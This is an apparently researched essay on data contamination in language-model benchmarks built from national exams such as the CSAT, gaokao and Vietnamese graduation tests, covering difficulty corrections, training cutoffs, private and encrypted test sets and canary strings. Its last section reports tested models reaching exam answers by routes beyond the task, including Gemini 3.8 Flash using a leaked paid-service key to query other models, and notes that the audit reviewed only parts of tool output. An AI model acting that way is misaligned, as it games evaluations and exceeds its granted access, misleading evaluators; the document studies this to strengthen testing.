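On the same day, *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은* (이, 2026) reported a test by Soonchunhyang University. The latest OpenAI and Google models scored 450 out of 450, and the best Korean model, LG's K-EXAONE 2.5, scored more than 35 points lower. No developer could have trained a model on the exam in one day, so exposure to these questions cannot explain the gap.

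JFinBench covers a wider range of subjects, and its six exams took place between May and August 2026, after every training cutoff that developers had reported. Sugiura and colleagues ran each of 12 models three times without tools and gave the exams equal weight. Claude Fable 5 averaged 95.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 93.6% and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 83.4%.

### Correcting for a harder or easier exam

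If a model does worse on a new paper, the paper may simply be harder. Candidates' results offer a way to correct for this, since people sat both exams under similar conditions:

corrected drop = (model's old score − model's new score) − (candidates' old score − candidates' new score)

Suppose a model scores 90% on older papers and 84% on the new one, while the candidates averaged 60% and 57% respectively. The model's score fell by 6 points and the candidates' by 3, so the corrected drop is 6 − 3 = 3 points, which is the part that might come from contamination.

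Three points is far too small to detect with one short exam. If the new paper has 46 questions, like the CSAT mathematics paper, the standard error of the model's new score is:

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 46) ≈ 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points

This treats the 46 questions as a random sample of those the examiners could have set. Two standard errors either side of the corrected 3-point drop give a range of about −8 to 14 points, and allowing for uncertainty in the other scores would widen it. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points, half the size of the drop, would take about 600 new questions, or 13 annual CSAT mathematics papers. Combining several subjects from one year is quicker.

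The correction also assumes that a change in difficulty affects people and models equally. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give good reasons to doubt this in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*. They tested eight models on Vietnam's high-school graduation exams of 2025 and 2026, using the education ministry's marking rules and its published distributions of candidates' marks.

These exams changed sharply in difficulty between 2025 and 2026, with seven of the 11 subjects becoming harder. In Economics and Law, a mark of 6 out of 10 was higher than the marks of 8% of candidates in 2025 and 74% in 2026, and the number of perfect marks fell from 1,451 to 2. A researcher who compared only the models' raw marks could easily mistake the effect of harder questions for evidence of contamination.

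However, across 18 complete exams, no model's marks correlated significantly with the candidates' average marks. Candidates did worst in the 2025 mathematics exam, averaging 4.78 out of 10, but Qwen3.5-27B scored 10. These correlations compare whole exams in different subjects, so people and models might still agree on whether this year's history paper is harder than last year's. If they don't, subtracting the change in candidates' average marks adds noise instead of removing it.

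A strong model may also be much less sensitive to difficulty than people are. Park and colleagues measured this across the questions in KCSAT-ML. When the candidates' error rate was 10 points higher, Claude Opus 4.5's was about 3.2 points higher with extended reasoning, and GPT-5.1's only 1.4. A more flexible correction therefore multiplies the candidates' change by a factor *b*:

corrected drop = (model's old score − model's new score) − *b* × (candidates' old score − candidates' new score)

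With *b* = 0.32, as for Claude Opus 4.5, the adjusted drop in the example is 6 − 0.32 × 3, or about 5 points instead of 3. The simple formula would have overstated how much of the drop was due to difficulty. These slopes come from comparing individual questions rather than exam years, so they are only a rough guide to *b*.

Nguyen and colleagues checked their results for contamination by estimating how much the models' marks would have changed between 2025 and 2026 if the candidates' marks had stayed the same. Across ten subjects, the estimate was not significantly different from zero. They rightly do not treat this as proof that there was no contamination. Ten subjects are few, and their two strongest models scored full marks on eight of the 18 complete exams, so some comparisons had little room to show a change.

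A second model's scores may measure an exam's difficulty better than the candidates' scores do. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.5 ranked the 18 exams in a similar order (a correlation of 0.86, where 1 means identical). The second model would serve as a control, as it does for matched and clean questions, and its scores would replace the candidates' in the formula. It would be a model released before either exam, because a control with the same contamination as the tested model would cancel out the effect of contamination.

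Uncorrected results can be hard to interpret. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares three models on competition problems from before and after their training cutoffs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on the earlier problems, which the paper attributes to contamination. All three models did better on earlier problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but on two other competitions the pattern was mixed or reversed. Contamination should not make a model worse on old problems, so chance or differences in difficulty must explain at least some of the results.

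### KCSAT-ML's check by exam year

Park and colleagues looked for contamination in KCSAT-ML by plotting accuracy for each exam year from 2014 to 2025. They based the check on GPT-5, whose training data ended around September 2024. The 2025 CSAT took place two months later, so a model relying on memorized answers should do worse on it than on earlier exams. GPT-5's accuracy showed no such drop, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the same pattern.

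High scores make this check weak evidence about contamination. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5 averaged 94.1% on the 339 questions and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 99.4%. If Gemini 3 Pro would have scored 97% without any exposure, contamination added only 2.4 points, which is less than one question on the 2025 paper, since each exam year has about 28 questions. For GPT-5, the standard error on 28 questions is about 4.5 points, so only a drop of roughly nine points or more would stand out.

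Timing is a further problem because the whole check depends on one exam. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's cutoff as 1 January 2025, about seven weeks after the 2025 CSAT. Gemini 3.1 Pro also has a January 2025 cutoff, so Gemini 3 Pro, released between the two, probably does too. It would then have no post-cutoff exam in KCSAT-ML. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 49.3%, which left room for a drop to show, but Anthropic's documentation says its training data runs to July 2025. The only model with a clear post-cutoff exam was therefore already scoring near the ceiling.

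Park and colleagues make a stronger argument from the models' scores without extended reasoning. A model that had memorised the final answers should be able to give them without reasoning first, but GPT-5 scored only 7.7% when it had to answer immediately.

This argument works best for the 136 questions that were short-answer in the original exam. The other 203 were multiple-choice, and KCSAT-ML removed their options. The official key gives only an option number for these, so a model that had memorised "4" would still get the new version wrong. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might have memorised worked solutions that it can reproduce only when it has room to write them out.

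The November 2025 CSAT paper would make a better test for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, since both models came out before it. GPT-5's perfect scores on that paper suggest that it can do well on CSAT questions without having memorised them.

### How far to trust a cutoff date

Many developers do not report a cutoff, including those of nine of the 12 models in JFinBench. Where dates exist, they come from the developers themselves, and Sugiura and colleagues warn that definitions vary and that a stated date may differ from the effective one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gives January 2025 as the limit of its most reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of its training data. An exam from April 2025 would be post-cutoff only by the January date.

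A cutoff may also cover only the first stage of training. Because that stage is so expensive, developers often build several models on the same initial training and then fine-tune each one on newer data. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) therefore argues that contamination remains possible whenever the exam came out before the model. Its example is the theory exam of the International Physics Olympiad, held on 21 July 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a January 2025 cutoff, but Google released it on 19 February 2026, seven months after the exam.

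OpenAI did not check whether GPT-4's post-training data contained exam questions. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, it considered any particular question unlikely to appear there, because that dataset was much smaller than the pretraining data. This argument is weaker now that developers fine-tune models on large collections of problems with known answers, since past exams are a convenient source of such problems.

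A model's release date is a safer limit than its training cutoff, as long as the researcher tests the version released on that date. Open-weight models are easiest to check because anyone can keep the original file. A company can update a commercial model without changing its name, so researchers should record the exact version.

By this stricter standard, JFinBench is less fresh than its cutoffs suggest. Only Kimi K2.6 came out before all six exams:

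| Model | Released in 2026 | Reported cutoff | Tax accountant exam (August) | Average of the other five (May–June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | April | None | 25.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | January 2026 | 79.4% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K3 | July | None | 48.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | April 2026 | 73.7% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | March 2026 | 60.7% | 94.4% |
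| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | None | 48.1% | 90.5% |

Kimi K2.6 scored much lower than the later Kimi models, but it is also a weaker model, so the gap is not evidence that the later models had seen the exams.

The tax accountant exam allows a better comparison because it took place between the releases of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. If the developer had added the exam to the later training data, K3.1 Pro should have gained most on that exam. Instead, it gained about four points on the other five exams and nothing on the tax exam. Claude Fable 5 came out before the tax exam and still beat GPT-6 Astra, which came out after it. With only 40 tax questions, these comparisons could miss a small benefit from training on the exam, but they show no sign of a large one.

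### Reused questions and the end of freshness

A new exam can contain old questions. About 42% of the questions that Huang and colleagues extracted from Taiwan's exam papers were reprints, so a new Taiwanese exam may include many questions that models saw in training. Researchers can check each new exam against the archive and report scores on new and reprinted questions separately.

New questions can also use familiar material. Under Korean government policy, about half of the CSAT's questions draw on study books published by the national educational broadcaster, and the Korean-language paper may reuse a poem from them. A model could have read the poem, and commentary on it, long before the exam. Human candidates prepare from the same books, so this overlap matters mainly for claims that the model can interpret a poem it has never seen.

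An exam can enter training data as soon as it is published. Vietnam's ministry released its 2026 exams on 19 June 2026, so only models from before that date are certain not to have been trained on them. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* recommends continually updating benchmarks with competitions from the previous three to six months, but a newly released model may have been trained on even these.

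Each exam's short lifespan makes it difficult to compare new models with old ones. If a model released in 2027 scores 100% on the 2027 CSAT, it will match Claude Opus 5.5's result in English reading and mathematics, but it may have trained on the questions. Giving both models the next new exam is fairer, but the older model must still be available. Scores on different years' exams can be compared without rerunning the older model, but they reflect changes in difficulty as well as progress. Nguyen and colleagues therefore report a model's percentile among the candidates who sat the same exam.

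A score published the day after an exam may depend on a provisional answer key. Researchers can solve this by saving the models' responses from the day of the test and marking them again when the final key appears.

### What a high new score says about older scores

A high score on a new exam paper shows that the model can answer questions of that kind without having seen them. If the same model scores similarly on older papers of about equal difficulty, under the same settings, memorisation is not needed to explain that result. The gap between the scores also limits how much contamination could have raised the older one. If a model scores 97% on a new paper and 99% on old ones, contamination probably added about two points, give or take the effects of difficulty and chance.

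A model's perfect score on a new CSAT does not show that the old papers were absent from its training data, because it may have memorised every past paper and still be able to solve a new one.

A result in one subject may not apply to others. A model can solve a new mathematics question using general methods, but it may answer a question about local law correctly only because its training data included an old exam paper covering the same point. A perfect score on a new mathematics exam is therefore weak evidence that the model's score on past legal exams is free of contamination.

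Results for one model do not apply to others, so Claude Opus 5.5's results in 2026 cannot show whether GPT-4's scores in 2023 were inflated. Contamination is less important for judging what current models can do because they succeed on new papers, but the drops in GPT-4's gaokao mathematics scores remain unexplained.

Old and new scores from separate studies are especially hard to compare. In KCSAT-ML, gpt-oss-20B scored at most 67.8% on old CSAT mathematics questions, far below its 95.7 on the new exam. Contamination would produce the opposite pattern. The old score was probably lower because the older set had a larger share of hard questions, had no answer options, and used text extracted by OCR, while people had transcribed the new exam. Testing whether old scores are inflated requires preparing both sets of questions in the same way.

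## Keeping questions and answers away from models

A new exam paper is a clean test only until developers can train on it. Benchmark builders who want to use the same questions for longer can keep them private, reword them, or publish them in a form that web crawlers cannot easily read. These measures protect only the builders' own copy, so a model can still learn the questions from the exam body's PDF if that remains online.

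### UNED-ACCESS 2024, a private test set

The most obvious protection is not to publish the questions. Sánchez Salido, Morante and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance*, using entrance exams from UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university, where they work. Their benchmark, UNED-ACCESS 2024, has 1,003 multiple-choice questions in 11 subjects, from exams held between 2009 and 2022 for applicants over 25. The exam papers were in a repository open only to UNED users. The university does not normally release the answers, but it gave the researchers the official keys.

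A professional translator then produced an English version. To keep the text private, the translator used no machine translation, worked on a local computer and deleted the files afterwards.

The researchers tested 12 models on both versions. They also tested them on 2,822 public MMLU questions from the ten subjects closest in level and content. Some UNED questions have three options and others four, so the researchers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing. With *M* options, it is:

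kappa = (accuracy − 1/*M*) / (1 − 1/*M*)

Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect paper scores 1. On a four-option exam, an accuracy of 80% gives (0.80 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.73. Eight of the models scored as follows:

| Model | UNED, Spanish original | UNED, English translation | MMLU, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
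| Gemma 2 27B | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Leniachat-Gemma-2B | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

In English, nine of the 12 models did better on the private UNED questions than on MMLU. If exposure had greatly raised the MMLU scores, the models should have done worse on the private questions. The two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.98). Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that contamination may not matter much for general knowledge, but they note that the UNED questions may be easier, or that models may have seen similar questions elsewhere.

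The correlation cannot show whether exposure raised MMLU scores, because it would stay high if every model's score had risen by about the same amount. The models also range from very weak to very strong, and almost any two reasonable exams would rank them in a similar order.

Some solved exam papers were also available online. A preliminary web search found no large collection of them, but it did find occasional PDFs with the right answers marked in pen, usually from academies that prepare candidates. The researchers did not measure how many of their questions appeared in such PDFs.

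Three of the researchers, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), later looked for memorisation more directly in *None of the Others* by replacing the correct option with "none of the other answers" in both UNED-ACCESS and the full MMLU. On average, models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private UNED-ACCESS questions. The researchers take the larger fall on MMLU as a sign of contamination.

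Another possible explanation is that nearly half of the UNED questions have only three options, so a model has to rule out two wrong answers instead of three. The researchers also report larger losses in a question's original language than in translation, which would fit memorisation. However, their published figures show almost no difference when averaged across models, with a loss on MMLU of 57% in English and 58% in Spanish, and on UNED-ACCESS of 50% in both.

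Even a perfectly sealed set would leave other ways for a model to gain an advantage. Angulo and colleagues identify five routes by which a model can reach an answer without the ability claimed, and keeping the questions private closes only the first:

- The training data contains the question itself.
- It contains the source the examiner worked from, such as a published case report.
- It reveals how an event turned out, when the question asks for a prediction.
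- It contains so many questions of the same pattern that the model can skip the intended reasoning.
- The model finds the answer during the test.

The fourth route could affect UNED-ACCESS, because examiners tend to reuse the same kinds of question. The second route is often harmless. For example, reading the statutes is legitimate preparation for a law exam.

### MMLU-CF, rewritten and half closed

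A builder whose questions are already public can change them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MMLU-CF*, describe a benchmark that Microsoft built from multiple-choice questions on public websites. They extracted 2.7 million questions, reduced these to 20,000 through a series of filters, and applied three rules:

1. GPT-4o rewords the question, and people check that the meaning has stayed the same.
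2. A program shuffles the options, but leaves a final "all of the above" or "none of the above" in place.
3. With a probability of 50%, the program replaces one option at random with "none of the other choices". If it removes the correct option, the new one becomes the correct answer.

The second rule is easy to apply to official exams. *Empowering Smaller Models* (2025), for example, describes a test set of Ukrainian exam questions with shuffled answer options. Shuffling stops a model from relying on a memorised answer letter, but the model can still rely on the memorised text of the answer.

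GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the finished MMLU-CF. To separate the effects of the rules, Zhao and colleagues applied them one after another to both benchmarks:

| Questions | GPT-4o, MMLU | GPT-4o, MMLU-CF | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0% | 79.8% | 68.1% | 63.8% |
| Reworded | 86.1% | 78.6% | 66.3% | 62.3% |
| Reworded and shuffled | 85.0% | 77.9% | 65.2% | 61.8% |
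| All three rules | 79.8% | 73.4% | 59.1% | 57.1% |

GPT-4o scored 8.2 points lower on the original MMLU-CF questions than on MMLU, so more than half of its 14.6-point drop occurred before any rewriting. This was at least partly because the builders had deliberately selected harder questions. The third rule caused most of the remaining drop, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes questions harder.

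Rewording questions and shuffling answer choices should leave the difficulty about the same. Together, these changes lowered GPT-4o's score by 3.0 points on MMLU and 1.9 on MMLU-CF, a difference of 1.1 points. The difference was 0.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These differences are a better guide than the overall drop in scores from MMLU to MMLU-CF to how much more contaminated MMLU was, though they would not reflect contamination that affected both benchmarks equally.

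The ranking changed too, although the top five models kept their places. Qwen2-72B fell seven places and Gemma 2 27B rose six. Some of these changes probably come from the MMLU scores, which Zhao and colleagues took from different sources. A few of those sources used different instructions or a corrected version of MMLU.

Zhao and colleagues publish 10,000 of the questions and keep the other 10,000 private. To get a score on the private half, developers submit a model and Zhao's team runs the test. The two halves are similar in subject and difficulty, and models currently score about the same on both. If a later model does much better on the public half, its developer probably trained it on those questions. At GPT-4o's level of accuracy, the standard error of the difference between the halves is about 0.6 points, so a gap of more than 1.3 points would be unlikely to occur by chance.

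An exam benchmark could publish half its questions and withhold the other half, as MMLU-CF does, but the gap between a model's scores on the two halves would reveal only training on the published file. Both halves of MMLU-CF come from public websites, and both halves of an exam benchmark would come from public exam papers. A model that had learned the original questions would score higher on both halves, so the gap would stay near zero.

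### Encrypted files, gated downloads and canary strings

Some builders want to let anyone download the questions without letting crawlers collect them. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) recommends putting the test file in a password-protected archive and publishing the password beside it. Researchers can open the archive in seconds, but crawlers collect only encrypted data. Ordinary compression is not enough, because some crawlers unpack compressed files automatically.

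"Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text" recommends a licence that forbids adapted versions, so that nobody reposts the questions in plain text. This may not work, because Creative Commons licences let users change a file's format, and removing the password from a protected file may count as only a format change. Taiwan's exam questions have no copyright at all, so a licence could not stop anyone from reposting them.

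A gated download requires users to log in and accept conditions, or wait for approval. This keeps out ordinary crawlers, and the host knows who has downloaded a copy. Jacovi and colleagues point out that an approved user may still repost the file somewhere less secure. Builders should also turn off the dataset website's preview, which can display the questions as plain text, and avoid printing test-set questions in their papers.

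A canary string is a long random code that builders put in every file of a benchmark. It appears nowhere else, so a model developer can search the training data for it and delete any document that contains it. It can also help detect a leak, because a model that can reproduce the code has almost certainly trained on text containing it. But the code keeps questions out of training data only if the developer runs the search, and the search misses copies of the questions that omit the code. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, carried a canary string. Sainz and colleagues recount that OpenAI still found parts of the benchmark had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and stopped using it to evaluate the model.

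All three measures depend on developers' cooperation. Jacovi and colleagues say they assume that developers want clean tests and leak questions only by accident. A developer who wanted to train on the benchmark could enter the password, accept the conditions and delete the code. The measures are still worthwhile because they take little effort and prevent accidental leaks, which may well be more common than deliberate misuse.

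Builders can also publish the questions but hide the answers, and have users submit their models' answers to a website for scoring. This stops a model from learning the key from the benchmark file. However, a model's developer can have someone answer the questions, or may do so unknowingly if an annotator comes across them among other training material. If the questions come from an official exam, anyone can look up the published key.

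### Whether PDFs and mock exams are safer

Several benchmark papers argue that questions taken from document files are less likely to appear in training data than questions taken from web pages. *KMMMU* expects less contamination because many of its questions were digitised from PDFs, which it considers less exposed to large-scale crawling than question-and-answer websites. *Measuring Taiwanese Mandarin Language Understanding* (2024) gives the same reason for using PDF and Word files, including papers from Taiwan's Ministry of Examination, but concedes that this is generally no guarantee. The Chinese benchmarks C-Eval and CMMLU were early examples of this approach.

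*E-EVAL* (2024), a benchmark of Chinese school questions, also avoids the gaokao and other national exams. It uses homework, mock tests and small local exams, again mostly from PDF and Word files. A local mock test probably has fewer copies online than the gaokao, which newspapers and cram schools reproduce every year. But a mock test lacks the official standing and national results that make a gaokao score meaningful.

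The argument assumes that crawlers ignore PDFs and that nobody has copied the questions onto ordinary web pages. The first assumption has become weaker. In 2025, for example, Hugging Face released FinePDFs, a large public training corpus made entirely from PDFs.

The second assumption failed for C-Eval. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* describes a search for 1,346 of its questions. The researchers joined each question to its correct answer, looked for the result with Bing, and checked whether the matching pages were in Common Crawl. They allowed for small differences in wording. They found 616 of the questions (45.8%), 547 of them with the answer. They also found 29.1% of the questions they checked from MMLU and 1.1% of those from Winogrande, a reasoning benchmark whose questions people had written from scratch.

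C-Eval had the highest rate of the six benchmarks in the study, even though its questions came from PDF and Word files. The report attributes this to how widely people share and discuss exam questions. The search ran to October 2023, several months after C-Eval's release, so some pages may have copied the benchmark instead of the exams. Every query also contained the answer, which made the search more likely to find pages that gave it. Even so, using PDF sources did not keep these questions off the web.

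This does not rule out a smaller benefit, since the same questions might have leaked even more if they had come from web pages. A researcher could test this by searching a training corpus that predates the benchmark's release for questions of the same age from one exam, some available only as PDFs and others also on question-sharing websites. If a much smaller share of the PDF-only questions appeared in the corpus, that would support the argument. KMMMU would be a convenient starting point because it contains both crawled and digitised questions, though the two groups come from different exams.

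Even if one benchmark builder takes care to keep exam questions away from models, another may publish the same questions. *Measuring Taiwanese Mandarin Language Understanding* and OpenTWBench both draw on the ministry's archive, and OpenTWBench has published more than 250,000 of those questions as clean text.

### The official paper stays online

Hiding a benchmark built from a national exam does little to keep the questions away from models, because they were already public. If a builder encrypts 5,000 licensing questions but the ministry keeps the papers and answer keys on its website, a developer who collects the ministry's PDFs still gets every question. Encryption works much better for newly written questions, or for exams like UNED's whose answers were never officially published.

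Defenders of encryption can reply that a benchmark is much more useful for training than the original exam PDFs, because its builders have already fixed the extraction errors and put each question next to its answer in a standard format. If they publish it unencrypted, a developer can add it to a set of worked examples within minutes, perhaps without noticing that it is a test.

This is a good reason not to publish a clean copy unnecessarily. The reason is weaker for popular exams, because cram schools have often already paired the questions with the answers. Developers can also make the repairs themselves, which language models have made much easier. Encryption removes one convenient copy, and how much this lowers the risk depends on how many others exist.

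A researcher could train one copy of a small model on the raw text of the exam papers and answer keys, and another on the clean benchmark, then compare how much each improved on the benchmark questions. If the first copy improved very little, encrypting the benchmark would be valuable even when the official papers were public.

### What secrecy costs

Keeping questions private prevents outsiders from checking them. Public scrutiny helped to uncover the faults in KMMLU, whereas users of a private set have to rely on the builders' own checks. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that errors may remain in MMLU-CF even though they used several language models to check it. Outsiders can estimate the error rate in its public half, and the rate in the closed half should be similar because the builders prepared both in the same way. However, outsiders cannot correct individual errors in the closed half.

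Closed sets are also expensive to run, because the builders have to test every model themselves. Jacovi and colleagues found that, across five datasets with hidden answers, the developers of about four models per dataset on average had cited the dataset without submitting results to its leaderboard. These developers had used the public development questions instead, so hiding the test answers did little to make their published scores more reliable.

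Testing a commercial model also reveals the questions to its provider. Sánchez Salido and colleagues protected their questions carefully during translation, then sent them, without the answers, to OpenAI and Anthropic to test four of the 12 models. The later study with "none of the other answers" revealed more because it sent commercial providers both the original and altered versions of each question. The correct answer is the option missing from the altered version, so anyone who kept both versions could work out most of the answer key.

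Jacovi and colleagues advise researchers to treat a question as compromised if the provider might use it for training, even though the provider may delete it or never train on it. They also advise withholding private questions until the provider offers a way to opt out. When they wrote in 2023, OpenAI excluded data sent through its API from training but not data typed into ChatGPT, and Google's Bard offered no such guarantee. These terms change, so researchers should check and save the ones in force on the day of the test. With open-weight models, researchers can avoid the problem by running them on their own computers.

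### Looking up answers during a test

A model with web access can find the answers while it is taking the test. Encrypting the benchmark does not prevent this if the exam body has published the answer key, and neither does using a newer exam. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of exposure. The mildest is a search result that reveals the benchmark's name or a question's identifier. The second is a page with helpful context, such as the article on which a question is based. The most serious is a page that contains both the question and its answer, so the model can simply copy it.

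Banning web access altogether would also prevent legitimate research. Accountants can look up the current law, and Sugiura and colleagues wanted to test how well models answered the JFinBench questions when they could look it up too. They gave each model a terminal and web access but prohibited the use of answer keys and cram-school solutions. The models most often consulted the government's database of statutes.

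The researchers then had another model, GPT-6 Luna, check the record of every attempt to see whether the tested model had opened answers or explanations for the exam, given a final answer that matched one shown in a search result, or tampered with the grading. With the test software common to all 12 models, each model attempted 321 questions three times, for a total of 11,556 attempts. Eight attempts (0.07%) scored zero for using answer material: four by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three by GLM 5.3 Flash and one by MiMo-V2.6-Flash.

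In all eight cases, the answer appeared in the short preview under a search result. The models had searched for legal or accounting terms, sometimes with the wording of an answer option, and several had tried to exclude answer pages. Sugiura and colleagues found no sign that the models were trying to find the answer key, but gave these attempts zero because the models had been exposed to the answers.

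These cases are too few to explain why web access helped. GLM 5.3 Flash's score rose from 57.7% to 87.6% with web access, but counting all eight attempts as correct would have added less than one point to any model's score. However, the audit may have missed other cases, because Luna was given only the first 1,500 and last 500 characters of each tool's output. An answer in the middle of a long page could have gone unnoticed.

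Some early experiments, which Sugiura and colleagues excluded from their results, show other ways answers could reach a model. They had accidentally omitted the image for an inheritance tax question and left a key to a paid AI service where the models could find it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash downloaded the question paper from the National Tax Agency, after reasoning that it would take only the figures and not the answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash used the key to send 59 requests to other models, asking them to solve the problem, identify the past or mock exam it came from, and explain how official solutions rounded a number. The instructions did not prohibit this at the time. An audit that checked only which web pages a model had opened would miss an answer supplied by another model.

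Angulo and colleagues do not count telling a model to avoid answer keys as a control, because the model may not comply. They recommend cutting off network access where possible and reviewing the record of each run. They also want evaluators to report these conditions with the score, because answers can leak into one run of a benchmark and not another.

For an exam that allows reference material, a tester could combine the two approaches by giving the model an offline copy of the statute database saved before exam day. The model could then look up the law but not the answer key.
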